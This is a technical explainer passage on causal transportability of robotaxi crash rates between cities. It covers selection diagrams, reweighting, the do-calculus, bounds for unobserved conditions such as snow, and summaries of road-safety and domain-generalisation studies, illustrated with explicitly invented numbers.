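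Pearl and Bareinboim call Z *S-admissible* if Z and X together d-separate the selection nodes from Y, in the diagram without the arrows that point into X, which the intervention removes. Put less formally, if two miles have the same conditions and the same driver, knowing which city each came from does not help to predict a crash. The formula then takes four lines:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

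= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first line only changes the notation. The second splits the probability by conditions, which is always allowed. The third drops s* from the crash probability, which S-admissibility permits. The fourth holds because the choice of driver doesn't change the weather or the time of day, so Z has the same distribution as it would without the intervention.

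Demographers call this arithmetic standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim trace it back about a century, and they are interested in why anyone should expect the rates within each group to be the same in two populations.

The first factor, P(y | do(x), z), is a causal rate, which researchers can estimate in a medical trial by randomising treatment. Robotaxi operators do not choose at random which miles their cars drive, so an analyst using service records has to assume that, within each stratum, the choice of miles is unrelated to how dangerous they are. This assumption fails for any stratum labelled simply "rain" if the operator suspends service before storms. Every stratum in the target must also have occurred in the source, since otherwise there is no rate to reweight.

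### An example with three strata

The invented example now has three strata and new numbers. The company has driven 50 million miles in City A, the source, and City B is the target.

| Stratum | Crashes per million miles in A | Share of miles in A | Share of miles in B | Miles driven in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 2 | 70% | 45% | 35 million |
| Dry, night | 4 | 25% | 25% | 12.5 million |
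| Rain | 8 | 5% | 30% | 2.5 million |

City A's overall rate is 0.70 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.8 crashes per million miles. If the only selection node points to the conditions, the three strata are S-admissible, and the transported rate for city B is 0.45 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.30 × 8 = 4.3 crashes per million miles.

The estimate for B is much less precise than the one for A. For rare, independent crashes, the variance of an estimated rate is roughly the rate divided by the miles. For A that gives 2.8 / 50 = 0.056, and a standard error (its square root) of 0.24. For B, the analyst weights each stratum's variance by the square of its share in B:

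0.45² × 2/35 + 0.25² × 4/12.5 + 0.30² × 8/2.5 ≈ 0.012 + 0.020 + 0.288 = 0.320

The standard error is now 0.57, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.2 to 5.4. Wet miles account for 90 per cent of the variance, because they make up only 2.5 million of the 50 million miles and reweighting to B multiplies their weight by six. For estimating B's rate, the 50 million miles in A give about as much precision as 13 million miles in B would.

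The company could improve the estimate most efficiently by driving in the rain. Another 12.5 million wet miles in A would halve the standard error to 0.28, while the same number of miles in A's usual mix of weather would only reduce it to 0.51. But that many wet miles would be hard to collect in A, where only 5 per cent of miles are wet.

Reweighting doesn't correct for a mechanism that differs between the cities. Suppose that drivers in B behave differently in rain, so that the true rain rate there is 12 instead of 8. B's overall rate is then 0.9 + 1.0 + 3.6 = 5.5. The formula still gives 4.3, and 5.5 lies just outside the interval. More miles in A would make the analyst more confident in the same wrong figure, since with 500 million miles the interval would shrink to between 3.9 and 4.7.

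### Cases that need no weights, or different ones

Pearl and Bareinboim call a result directly transportable when it holds in the target without adjustment, so that P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)). This happens when the two cities differ only in who normally drives, for example because people in one take robotaxis more often. The selection node then points to X, and a randomised study in the source city removes the influence of those habits. It also happens when the cities differ only in a record that has no effect on crashes, as with the city that labelled damp roads "wet".

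At the other extreme, the target's own data may be enough, which Pearl and Bareinboim call trivial transportability. In their simplest case, there is a selection node on the outcome and no confounding, and the transport formula is P*(y | x), the rate observed in the target. The human benchmark is usually trivially transportable. Before robotaxis arrive in City B, humans drive all the miles there, so B's crash records and mileage give the human rate and the analyst needs no data from A. The ADS rate can't be measured this way until the cars have driven enough in B. A relative safety claim made before launch therefore compares a transported rate for the ADS with a measured rate for humans, and only the ADS rate depends on the selection diagram.

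The weights need more care when Z is something that X affects. Suppose that the ADS leaves long gaps, so other drivers cut in front of it more often than they cut in front of humans. Cutting in is then a mediator, a variable through which the choice of driver affects crashes. Suppose also that drivers in the target are pushier, so a selection node points to cutting in. The formula for this case is

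P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The transport formula's weights are P*(z | x), the frequency of cut-ins in the target city when the ADS is driving. In a separate invented example, the ADS crashes 2 times per million miles without a cut-in and 10 times per million miles with one. In the source city, cut-ins occur on 10 per cent of its miles, so its overall rate is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If cut-ins occur on 20 per cent of miles in supervised test drives in the target, the transported rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. An analyst who instead used the cut-in frequency for ordinary traffic in the target, say 5 per cent, would forecast 2.4.

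This formula is attractive for robotaxis because cut-ins are far more common than crashes, so a test team with safety operators on board can measure the frequency of cut-ins within a few weeks. But the observed frequency P*(z | x) must equal the frequency under an intervention. If the team avoids rush hour, for example, it will record too few cut-ins. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that a second randomised experiment in the target would remove the need for this assumption. A company could run one by randomly assigning shifts to the ADS or to human drivers.

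An unmeasured cause of both cut-ins and crashes is a more serious problem. Suppose dense traffic makes both more likely and nobody records density. Cutting in is then a collider between the selection node and density, so comparing miles with a cut-in opens a path from the city to the crash. In a city where people cut in even on empty roads, a cut-in is a weaker sign of dense traffic, and the crash rate on miles with a cut-in will differ from the source city's rate of 10. The analyst has to measure density and include it in Z.

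### What the do-calculus can decide

Larger diagrams can have several selection nodes and dozens of paths, and an analyst may not see at once whether any formula exists. The *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). Each applies when a particular d-separation holds in the diagram:

1. Add or drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, given everything else in the expression.
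2. Replace an action with an observation, or the reverse, when nothing confounds the two.
3. Add or drop an action that has no effect on the outcome.

Pearl and Bareinboim use these rules to test whether an effect is transportable. The analyst starts with P(y | do(x), s) and tries to rewrite it so that s appears only in terms without a do. If this succeeds, the effect is transportable. Terms without s are the same in both cities, so the analyst can estimate them from the source experiment. Terms with s but no do require only observational data, which the analyst can collect in the target city. A term with both would require an experiment in the target city, which the method is meant to avoid.

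The result can be a formula that nobody would have guessed. For one diagram, Pearl and Bareinboim derive

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

The two terms with a do-operator come from the source experiment, and the other two come from observations in the target city. An analyst can tell from the formula, before any fieldwork, that nobody needs to measure the two remaining variables in the diagram.

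The step-by-step procedure in that paper is easy to apply but misses some transportable effects. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) replaces it with an algorithm that finds a formula whenever one exists. The algorithm splits the effect into smaller parts and tries to take each part directly from the source or compute it from observations in the target. If neither is possible for some part, it returns a structure in the diagram (an "s-hedge") that proves no formula exists. The paper also proves that the three rules are *complete*, meaning that applying them in the right order yields a formula for every transportable effect.

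The smallest case in which transport is impossible has an arrow from X to Y, a hidden variable U that affects both, and a selection node on Y. The proof uses two models that are identical in the source city but differ in the target. In both, U is a fair coin toss and X copies it. In the source, Y equals 1 only when X and U differ. In the target, Y equals 1 only when X and U match in the first model, and always equals 1 in the second. Because X always copies U when nobody intervenes, Y is always 1 in the target observations under either model. But if someone set X to 1 for everyone in the target, Y would equal 1 half the time in the first model and always in the second. Both models fit the source experiments and the target observations, so no method of analysis could use those data to choose between them.

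Because the algorithm is complete, it finds a transport formula whenever one can be derived from the given diagram and kinds of data. If it fails, no such formula exists, and an analyst can look for another variable to measure. Completeness doesn't show that the diagram is right. It also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, so an effect can be transportable in theory even when the cars have driven far too few miles in wet conditions to estimate it.

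A negative verdict can also be too pessimistic. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis because they allow every variable to change the effect of every other. An analyst who makes stronger assumptions can sometimes transfer more results. In the earlier two-city example, the ratio between the crash rates of humans and the ADS stayed constant because rain was assumed to multiply both by the same factor. This is an assumption about the form of the effects, which the arrows and selection nodes do not specify.

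### Kinds of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of distribution shift for a system that predicts an outcome from recorded features. Pearl and Bareinboim don't use the names of these shifts, but their definition of a selection node implies where the node goes in a causal diagram for each one.

| Kind of shift | What differs between the cities | Position of the selection node | What carries over |
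|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each combination of features occurs | A recorded cause of the outcome | The outcome rate for each combination of features |
| Label shift | How often each outcome occurs | The outcome, in a diagram where it causes the features | The features that typically go with each outcome |
| Concept shift | The outcome rate for the same features | The outcome, in a diagram where the features cause it | Nothing about this mechanism without further data or assumptions |

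The reweighting formula accounts for City B's extra rain, which is a covariate shift, but not for its higher crash rate in the same rain, which is a concept shift.

Label shift is more common in the car's perception software than in crash statistics. A cyclist in front of the camera causes a certain pattern of pixels, so the outcome (the kind of object) causes the features (the image). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software reports a cyclist for 90 per cent of cyclists and for 1 per cent of other objects. About 65 per cent of these reports are correct where cyclists make up 2 per cent of objects, and about 91 per cent where they make up 10 per cent. The camera and the software work the same way in both places, so an engineer who knows the new share of cyclists can recalculate the reliability of a report.

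The same increase in cyclists is a covariate shift for an analyst forecasting crashes, because cyclists are among the causes of crashes. So the name for a shift depends on the question as well as the city. It also depends on what the analyst has recorded, as with City B's rain rate.

### Unmeasured causes and coarse strata

Suppose rain is more dangerous in B because traffic slows down less there. On rainy miles, the ADS has 6 crashes per million miles when the surrounding traffic slows and 14 when it doesn't, and these two rates are the same in both cities. In A, traffic slows on 75 per cent of rainy miles, which gives 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 14 = 8 crashes per million rainy miles. In B, it slows on 25 per cent, which gives 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 14 = 12.

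An analyst who hasn't recorded traffic speed finds that the rain rate has changed and calls this a concept shift. Recording speed would let the analyst split the rain miles into slow and fast traffic and reweight the two strata. These make up 7.5 and 22.5 per cent of B's miles, so the transported rate is 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.075 × 6 + 0.225 × 14 = 5.5, which is correct.

In general, the rate in a stratum is itself an average over whatever the analyst has not recorded. If U is an unrecorded cause of crashes,

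P(y | do(x), z) = Σ_u P(y | do(x), z, u) P(u | z)

Unless differences happen to cancel out, the left-hand side carries over only if U has the same distribution in both cities within each stratum. Pearl and Bareinboim use the same algebra to show why language skill could not be used in place of age in their example of Los Angeles and New York.

Strata can be too coarse even when every variable is on the list. For example, *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), a request to NHTSA from the US insurance-funded institutes IIHS and HLDI, cites research on automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians, a driver aid that human-driven cars also have. This braking reduces pedestrian crash risk by an estimated 32 to 33 per cent in daylight or under street lighting, but does not reduce it in the dark without street lighting.

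A single "night" stratum would combine lit and unlit roads. Suppose that, without the system, 80 per cent of night-time pedestrian crashes in one city would happen under street lights, against 20 per cent in another. A reduction of about a third under the lights and none elsewhere would then prevent about 27 per cent of night-time pedestrian crashes in the first city and 7 per cent in the second. If both cities had the same share of driving at night, reweighting by day and night would leave the first city's estimate unchanged, and the analyst would apply the wrong effect to the second.

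Finer strata make the forecast less precise. When the analyst splits City A's rain by traffic speed, only 625,000 of the 50 million miles fall into the most dangerous stratum, with about nine expected crashes. That stratum has a weight of 22.5 per cent in B, so the standard error of the forecast rises from 0.57 to 1.09. For a safety claim, the less precise estimate centred on 5.5 is clearly preferable to the more precise one centred on 4.3. But its interval, from about 3.4 to 7.6, may be too wide to support a launch. Any real dataset involves this trade-off between finer strata and precision, and a selection diagram helps by showing which divisions matter. If a variable has no open path from a selection node to the crash, the analyst can leave it out.

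### Pedestrian beacons and automatic brakes

Davis and Gao (2019), in *Vehicle Automation and Transportability of Crash Modification Factors*, applied these methods to road safety. Highway engineers summarise the benefit of a safety measure as a crash modification factor, the expected number of crashes with the measure divided by the number without it. A factor of 0.3 means 70 per cent fewer crashes. Engineers estimated the existing factors on streets with human drivers, and Davis and Gao asked whether a factor would still hold once many cars braked automatically. Here the source and the target are the same kind of street at different times.

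They first worked through a toy case in which a crash occurs whenever the pedestrian or the driver is careless. At first, half of each group is careful. A new crossing treatment raises the share of careful pedestrians to 80 per cent, which reduces the crash probability from 0.75 to 0.6, a factor of 0.8. Automated vehicles then raise the share of careful drivers to 80 per cent. The crash probability is now 0.6 without the treatment and 0.36 with it, a factor of 0.6. The treatment affects pedestrians exactly as before, but it prevents a larger share of crashes because fewer of the people it makes careful are hit by a careless driver.

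If the treatment works on drivers instead, the factor moves in the opposite direction. In the second toy case, it again starts at 0.8 but rises to 0.92 when automated vehicles arrive, because most drivers are already careful and the treatment has less to improve. An engineer who knew only the original factor of 0.8 could not tell whether it would rise or fall.

To transport a factor with the ordinary formula, an engineer would need separate crash rates for careful and careless drivers, and crashes at any one kind of crossing are too rare for that. Davis and Gao used Bayes' theorem to derive a version that needs only the mix of drivers among the crashes. Let V be the driver's behaviour, and let CMF and CMF* be the factors in the old and new situations:

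CMF* = CMF × [Σ_v P(v | crash, treated) P*(v) / P(v)] ÷ [Σ_v P(v | crash, untreated) P*(v) / P(v)]

In the first toy case, careful drivers have a sixth of the crashes with the treatment and a third of those without it. The two sums are 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.6, as before.

Davis and Gao then turned to a real measure, the pedestrian hybrid beacon, a signal that helps people cross where there are no ordinary traffic lights. They cite factors of 0.31 from 21 sites in Tucson and 0.24 from a study of 27 sites. Even these inputs are uncertain, because the standard errors are about half as large as the estimates and CMF Clearinghouse's *Install a pedestrian hybrid beacon (PHB or HAWK)* lists a factor of 0.45, rather than 0.24, from the second study.

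To place the selection nodes, the researchers had to know how a beacon prevents crashes. It might make drivers brake, or it might make pedestrians wait for a safe gap. They simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian, with 500,000 crossing attempts for each combination of driver and pedestrian behaviour. A careful pedestrian stepped out only if the car was more than 200 feet away. Both explanations could reproduce the observed benefit. The factor was 0.20 when all pedestrians were careful and the share of drivers who braked rose from zero to 80 per cent. It was 0.33 when 80 per cent of drivers braked throughout and pedestrians went from all careless to all careful.

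Injury data helped to distinguish between the two explanations. When simulated drivers never braked, cars hit people at full speed, and only 9 per cent of collisions with careful pedestrians led to the mildest category of injury. Police in the Minneapolis–St Paul area had put 51 per cent of 940 comparable collisions in that category. The simulation fit best when 98 per cent of drivers braked and at most about 30 per cent of pedestrians were careful before a beacon was installed. Davis and Gao concluded that beacons probably work by changing what pedestrians do, though they called this explanation "not yet conclusive".

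Automatic braking changes reaction time and braking force, so both variables have selection nodes. In the simulation, human drivers reacted in 1.07 seconds on average, while the automatic system reacted in 0.5 seconds and braked harder. The beacon raised the share of careful pedestrians from 20 to 80 per cent.

| | Crashes per 1,000 encounters, no beacon | With beacon | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
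| Human drivers only | 5.20 | 1.34 | 0.258 |
| Half of cars brake automatically | 2.62 | 0.67 | 0.257 |
| Factor transported from the first row | | | 0.262 to 0.264 |

Automatic braking halved the number of crashes but left the factor almost unchanged. In the toy case, the factor changed because a careless pedestrian was hit no matter how careful the driver was. But in the simulation, fast braking protects careless and careful pedestrians in about the same proportion. The transported values depend slightly on how finely Davis and Gao divided the data, but all fall within the simulation's error bounds for the new situation (0.249 to 0.265).

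This agreement is modest evidence because the formula's inputs and the answer it had to match came from the same simulation. The exercise tests the algebra, not whether real beacons work this way. The inputs are also inconsistent. The reaction times that Davis and Gao list for the half-automatic fleet average 0.50 seconds, which fits a fleet where every car brakes automatically. A half-and-half mix would average nearly 0.8 seconds.

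The two situations also overlap very little. Under the distribution assumed for human drivers, fewer than one reaction in a thousand is as quick as 0.5 seconds. The formula divides by the frequency of such reactions, which gives them a large weight, so the result depends on a few very fast simulated drivers. The error was small in this case because the factor hardly varied with reaction time, but the same calculation could be badly off for an effect that did vary.

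Davis and Gao conclude that transport is possible in principle if we can explain how a measure prevents crashes. They add that estimates of how well measures work are plentiful, but rigorous explanations are "almost completely non-existent". They suggest building a national database from the event recorders in cars. A robotaxi company is in a better position because its cars log every encounter, including the ones that end safely.

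### Records that contain only severe crashes

Crash databases rarely include every crash. Police and insurers are more likely to hear about serious crashes, and some databases include only those. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues, 2016) examines how this affects a common type of study, which compares drivers who caused crashes with drivers who were in crashes but not at fault. The drivers not at fault are supposed to represent ordinary traffic, since in theory they were involved only by chance.

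In the diagram used by Dufournet and colleagues, alcohol makes a driver more likely to commit a fault and to drive fast, and speed makes a crash more likely to be severe. Drivers who were not at fault in severe crashes therefore tend to have been driving faster than ordinary traffic, and more of them will have been drinking. Because these drivers are the comparison group, alcohol looks less dangerous than it is. Dufournet and colleagues prove that under this diagram the true effect of alcohol cannot be recovered from such data, even after adjusting for age, sex and other common causes. In their numerical examples, the bias grows with the effects of alcohol on speed and of speed on severity.

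They apply this to a French study of 2,870 fatal crashes, which found that alcohol multiplied the odds of being responsible by 17.8 and cannabis by 1.65. In the same national data, drivers over the alcohol limit drove about 14 km/h faster than others, while cannabis had no clear relation to speed. So the alcohol figure is probably too low. The cannabis figure may be about right if faults and severe crashes are both rare.

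Restricting the data changes the rates but not the odds ratio within each stratum if inclusion depends only on the outcome and on variables the analyst has recorded. The odds ratio is biased when the factor under study also affects inclusion in another way, as alcohol does through speed.

Dufournet and colleagues studied human drivers, but a comparison between an ADS and humans can have the same structure. An ADS that keeps to the speed limit has less severe crashes, so its choice of speed affects which of its crashes enter a database of severe crashes. The database will include too many fast human drivers and hardly any ADS crashes. An analyst who compares the share of these crashes that each kind of driver caused therefore cannot tell how often either makes a mistake on the road.

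Dufournet and colleagues note that analysts might be able to recover some of the lost effects if they knew, from data outside the crash records, how common the exposure is among all drivers. For an ADS, the data needed are the miles it drove in each stratum. An analyst can use these to compute the rate of severe crashes per mile directly, without using drivers who were not at fault in other crashes to represent the rest of the traffic.

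## Bounds for conditions the source never showed

An analyst can reweight one city's crash rates for use in another only if every condition in the target city also occurred in the source evidence (overlap) and the mechanisms behind the rates are the same in both cities (invariance). If either assumption fails, the source records are consistent with many different crash rates in the target city, so the analyst can give only a range. Statisticians call the ends of this range bounds.

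### A City B with snow

City B in the three-stratum example had dry days, dry nights and rain. Suppose it also has snow on 10 per cent of its miles, and City A, where the company drove its 50 million miles, never has snow. The numbers are still invented.

| Stratum | Crashes per million miles in A | Share of miles in B | Contribution to B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| Dry, night | 4 | 25% | 1.0 |
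| Rain | 8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Snow | Unknown (r) | 10% | 0.1 × r |

The three known strata contribute 3.8 crashes per million miles, so City B's overall rate is 3.8 + 0.1r. To claim a rate of at most 5.0, the company needs evidence that r is at most 12, one and a half times the rate in rain. City A's records contain no such evidence, since they are compatible both with an ADS that never crashes in snow and with one that crashes on every snowy mile.

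Even the limit of 12 is generous, because it was calculated as if 3.8 were exact. With City A's mileage, 3.8 has a standard error of about 0.48 and a 95 per cent interval of 2.9 to 4.7. If the true figure were 4.7, r would have to be below 3, so snow would have to be safer than a dry road at night.

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) describes overlap as the requirement that every kind of person in the target population would appear in the trial if the trial grew without limit. City A does not meet this requirement for snow, since another 50 million miles there would still include none.

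Overlap can also exist in principle but be too small to use, a problem that *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) examines for clinical trials. If one mile in 10,000 in City A were snowy, the company's record would include about 5,000 snowy miles. By the rule of three, showing that r is at most 12 would take 250,000 snowy miles without a crash, and the company would have to drive 2.5 billion miles in City A to collect them. Until then, any estimate of r would depend heavily on the statistical model used to extrapolate from other weather.

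*Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) uses the term "transportable population" for the part of the target that the source can represent. Here it is 90 per cent of City B's miles. That share would stay the same if City B's weather records counted snow as rain, because the snowy miles would still have no counterpart in City A, but the analyst would not notice the gap.

### Three ways to handle the gap

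In *Transportability without positivity* (2023), Zivich, Edwards and colleagues compare three responses to missing overlap, also called a positivity violation. They wanted to estimate how much more often a clinic's patients would get tested for sexually transmitted infections if the clinic texted them an offer of a home kit instead of a walk-in test. They removed the women from the data of a 2,063-person trial and tried to predict the effect for a simulated clinic where 57 per cent of patients were women. Because they had the women's results, they could check each prediction.

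Applied to City B's snow, the three responses look like this:

| Response | Assumption about snow | Crashes per million miles in B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the target | None, because the claim leaves out snowy miles | 4.2 on the other 90% of miles |
| Drop the distinction | Snow is exactly as dangerous as rain (r = 8) | 4.6 |
| Model the missing stratum | Outside evidence puts r between 6 and 30 | 4.4 to 6.8 |

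Restricting the target didn't help the clinic, which still had to decide what to offer women. It is more realistic for a robotaxi operator, who can suspend service when it snows, though snow may start mid-trip. Dropping the distinction gives a figure below 5.0, but only because the analyst has assumed a convenient value for r. Zivich and colleagues point out that both restrictions are special cases of the third response, in which the model of the missing group contributes exactly zero. Assuming exactly zero is stronger than assuming a range of plausible values, even though it looks simpler.

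Outside evidence about snow might come from braking tests on a closed course or from the crash records of City B's human drivers. If humans there crash 20 times per million snowy miles, an analyst who limits r to 12 is claiming that the ADS crashes in snow at most 60 per cent as often as they do, and would still need a reason to believe that.

In the clinic study, neither restriction gave an accurate answer, but modelling the missing group did when the outside information was good. Zivich and colleagues took their accurate information from the full trial, including the women they had removed. The study therefore shows that the calculation works with the right inputs, but those are hard to get for a snowy city if the ADS has never driven in snow.

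### When City A's rain rate does not apply

Invariance can fail even where overlap holds. If drivers in City B respond to rain differently, as in the earlier example, the rain rate there is some other number, q, and the overall rate is

0.8 + 1.0 + 0.25q + 0.1r = 1.8 + 0.25q + 0.1r

Driving more rainy miles in City A would not determine q. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) likewise point out in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* that when no formula can transport a result, a larger sample from the source does not remove the uncertainty.

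Unlike r, q has useful limits because it is an average of the two rates given earlier for the ADS in rain, 6 when the surrounding traffic slows and 14 when it doesn't. It must therefore lie between 6 and 14 however City B's drivers behave. This puts the overall rate, before snow is included, between 3.3 and 5.3.

The upper end is already above 5.0, so evidence about snow alone could not support the claim, but evidence about traffic could lower that end. If roadside video in City B showed that traffic slows on at least half of the rainy miles, q could be no higher than 10 and the upper end would fall to 4.3. The company could then support its claim by showing that r is at most 7.

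### The worst target that fits the evidence

This calculation is a simple case of what Jalaldoust and colleagues call *partial transportability*. Bareinboim and Pearl needed only two conflicting models to prove that an effect has no transport formula. Jalaldoust and colleagues search all the models that fit the evidence and take the one with the worst result.

They mostly apply this to a classifier, a program that predicts which category something is in. Its *risk* is its average loss, which is its error rate if all mistakes count equally. The bound is the highest risk the classifier could have in the target under any set of causal models that reproduces the source data and agrees with the selection diagram.

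There are infinitely many such models, because a diagram doesn't limit how many hidden causes there are or how they work. A *canonical model* makes the search finite by grouping cases according to how they would respond. Take rainy miles, with two variables: whether the surrounding traffic slows, and whether the ADS crashes. Each mile must belong to one of four types:

- The ADS crashes whatever the traffic does.
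- It never crashes.
- It crashes only if the traffic slows.
- It crashes only if the traffic doesn't slow.

Worn tyres, spilled oil and every other hidden cause of a crash matter only by changing a mile's type. Traffic either slows or doesn't, and each mile has one of four types, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 combinations. A canonical model gives each combination a probability, and the eight probabilities add up to 1. It can reproduce anything that a more complicated model of these two variables could.

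The analyst sets up one canonical model for each source and one for the target, and imposes two kinds of constraint:

1. Each source model must reproduce the data from its source.
2. If a variable has no selection node for a given source, its response types must be as common in the target as in that source.

The last step is to find the probabilities that maximize the target risk. In Jalaldoust and colleagues' two-variable example, the risk and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming gives the exact maximum. This bound is *tight*, meaning that some model fitting all the evidence reaches it, so lowering it would require new data or further assumptions.

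For City B's rain, the crash variable has no selection node, so the four types of mile are equally common in both cities. Traffic has a selection node, so City B's drivers may slow arbitrarily rarely, or never. If nothing hidden affects both the traffic and the crashes, the worst case is that nobody slows, which gives 14 crashes per million rainy miles, as before.

A hidden common cause changes the result completely. Suppose standing water both slows traffic and makes cars skid, but nobody has recorded it. City A's records are then consistent with a model in which its traffic nearly always slows on miles where slowing prevents a crash and keeps its speed on miles where slowing would cause one. If City B's traffic did the opposite, every rainy mile there would end in a crash. Assuming that slowing never causes a crash lowers the worst case only to about three crashes in every four miles.

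Both figures are implausible, but the data and the diagram don't exclude them. So the useful limit of 14 came mainly from the assumption that the two variables have no hidden common cause. A hidden common cause doesn't always make the bounds this wide. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives an example with two sources and a hidden common cause where no formula for the target probability exists, but the data still confine it to an informative range.

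### Neural networks in place of response types

The number of response types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes has 2^(2^k) response types, which is 4 for one cause, 16 for two and 65,536 for four. In the diagram for Boston, the crash variable has four direct causes, most of which have far more than two values.

Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore replace the list of types with neural networks. Each variable has its own network, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. Where the diagram has no selection node, the source and target networks share the same weights. The analyst trains the source networks to reproduce the source data, then adjusts the remaining weights to maximize the target risk.

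The Neural-TR algorithm saves computation by first looking for groups of variables that it can learn from a single source. It trains those once, keeps them fixed, and searches only over the rest.

With unlimited data and an exact solution, the result is again a tight bound. In practice, the search moves uphill in small steps and may stop before it reaches the maximum. If it does, the reported worst case is too low, and a safety claim based on it would understate the possible risk.

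### Small tests with known answers

The first test uses a synthetic problem whose equations are known. The outcome depends on ten yes-or-no causes and a hidden factor. A separate signal tracks the hidden factor almost perfectly in both sources but no better than chance in the target. Another variable, caused by the outcome, copies the outcome 90 per cent of the time and the signal otherwise. Jalaldoust and colleagues compare three classifiers.

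| What the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in one target | Error in the worst target found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the signal | 1% | 4% | 49% | About 90% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | Little changed |
| The consequence only | 3% | 5% | 4% | About 5% |

Anyone choosing by source results would pick the classifier with errors of 1 and 4 per cent, but that classifier is useless in the target. The classifier that relies on the consequence does nearly as well in the sources and stays accurate elsewhere, because the link from outcome to consequence is the same everywhere. It also does better than the classifier that uses only causes, so anyone who chose by preferring causal features would have missed it.

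The figures for the worst target are probably too low. The diagram allows a target in which the signal is always the reverse of the hidden factor, and there the classifier that uses the signal would be wrong every time, compared with the reported 90 per cent. Similar reasoning gives an error rate of 10 per cent for the classifier that uses the consequence, where the reported figure is 5 per cent. The classifiers' ranking stays the same, but a company that quoted 5 per cent as an upper bound would understate the worst-case error by half, even on a problem with only 13 observed variables.

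The second test uses images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The classifier has to decide whether a digit is at least five. In the sources, colour agrees with the correct answer 90 and 80 per cent of the time, and in the target the relation between colour and answer may be anything. Jalaldoust and colleagues used Neural-TR to find the worst-case error of classifiers trained in three standard ways:

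| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Minimise the average error on the source data | 0.95 |
| Minimise the error on the worst source | 0.90 |
| Look for a predictor that works equally well in all sources | 0.65 |
| Causal Robust Optimization | 0.25 |

Random guessing has an error of 0.5, so each of the three standard methods does worse than chance in its worst target. The last row is the researchers' own method, which alternates between searching for the target where the current classifier does worst and retraining the classifier on data from all the targets found so far. In their illustration, an early classifier treated green as a sign of a high digit, so the search produced a target where high digits were red. After training on both kinds of data, the classifier ignored colour and used the shape.

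The comparison is uneven, as Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, because their method had the selection diagram and the others had no way to use one. The diagram identifies colour as the mechanism that may change. An engineer with that information could have removed the colour, and a classifier trained on grey images also has a worst-case error of 0.25. The method would be more valuable where nobody can remove the unreliable cue by hand, but this test doesn't cover that case.

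### Different mechanisms from different cities

The constraints apply to each source separately, so one source can supply a mechanism that another lacks. In a larger example from the same paper, one group of variables behaves as it does in the first source, and another behaves as it does in the second. The algorithm learns each of these groups from the matching source and searches only over a third group, which doesn't completely match either source.

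Combining several sources can also make up for a lack of overlap. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) gives the example of two trials of a blood pressure treatment, one in patients with mild high blood pressure and one in patients with severe high blood pressure. Neither trial alone covers a population with both kinds of patient, but together they do. This assumes that the effects in each trial hold for the matching part of the target population, and that each trial includes every kind of patient who occurs in that part.

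Suppose the company also operates in City C, where it has had 10 crashes in 1 million snowy miles. If snow is equally dangerous in both cities, r is about 10 and City B's rate is about 3.8 + 1.0 = 4.8. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 3.7 to 5.9, so the company still can't support a claim of at most 5.0. But under this assumption, the remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which the company can reduce by driving more miles in A's rain and C's snow.

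City C has to resemble City B only in snow. Its drivers can behave quite differently in rain, because the analyst takes the rain rate from City A. This differs from statistical pooling, which combines the cities' records of the same quantity. The analyst needs to check that "snow" refers to similar road conditions in B and C. If City C clears its streets faster, its snow rate may be too low for B.

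### From small experiments to a driving system

Driving is mostly an illustration in this literature. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, proposes using selection diagrams to decide which results carry over from a simulator to the road, but its example is conceptual. Jalaldoust and colleagues describe realistic applications as one of the main frontiers for methods based on causal diagrams.

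Crashes are much rarer than the events in these experiments. The smallest error in the tables above is 1 per cent, equivalent to 10,000 crashes per million miles. In the synthetic tests, Jalaldoust and colleagues evaluated each training step on 1,000 simulated cases. At 5 crashes per million miles, only about one in 200 samples of 1,000 miles would contain a crash, so the search would have almost no crash data to use.

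A bound can also satisfy the formal definition of partial transportability and be useless for judging safety. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) counts an effect as partially transportable if the evidence confines it to any interval narrower than the full range from 0 to 1. A bound of 0 to 0.5 on the probability of a crash per mile would qualify. An analyst could reduce the problem by bounding the frequency of a more common event, such as a cut-in, and then applying the earlier formula for cut-ins.

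The snow gap is even harder to handle because the method of Jalaldoust and colleagues assumes overlap, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring in each domain. If the source never has snow, the shared crash mechanism imposes no limit on r, so someone has to supply one.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) takes a more restrictive approach to targets that nobody has observed. It considers only the shifts from the source that the analyst judges plausible and reports the worst case among them. If the analyst in the invented example assumed that snow is at most three times as dangerous as rain, r would be at most 24 and the overall rate at most 6.2. This bound is far more informative than one crash per mile, but someone has to justify the factor of three.

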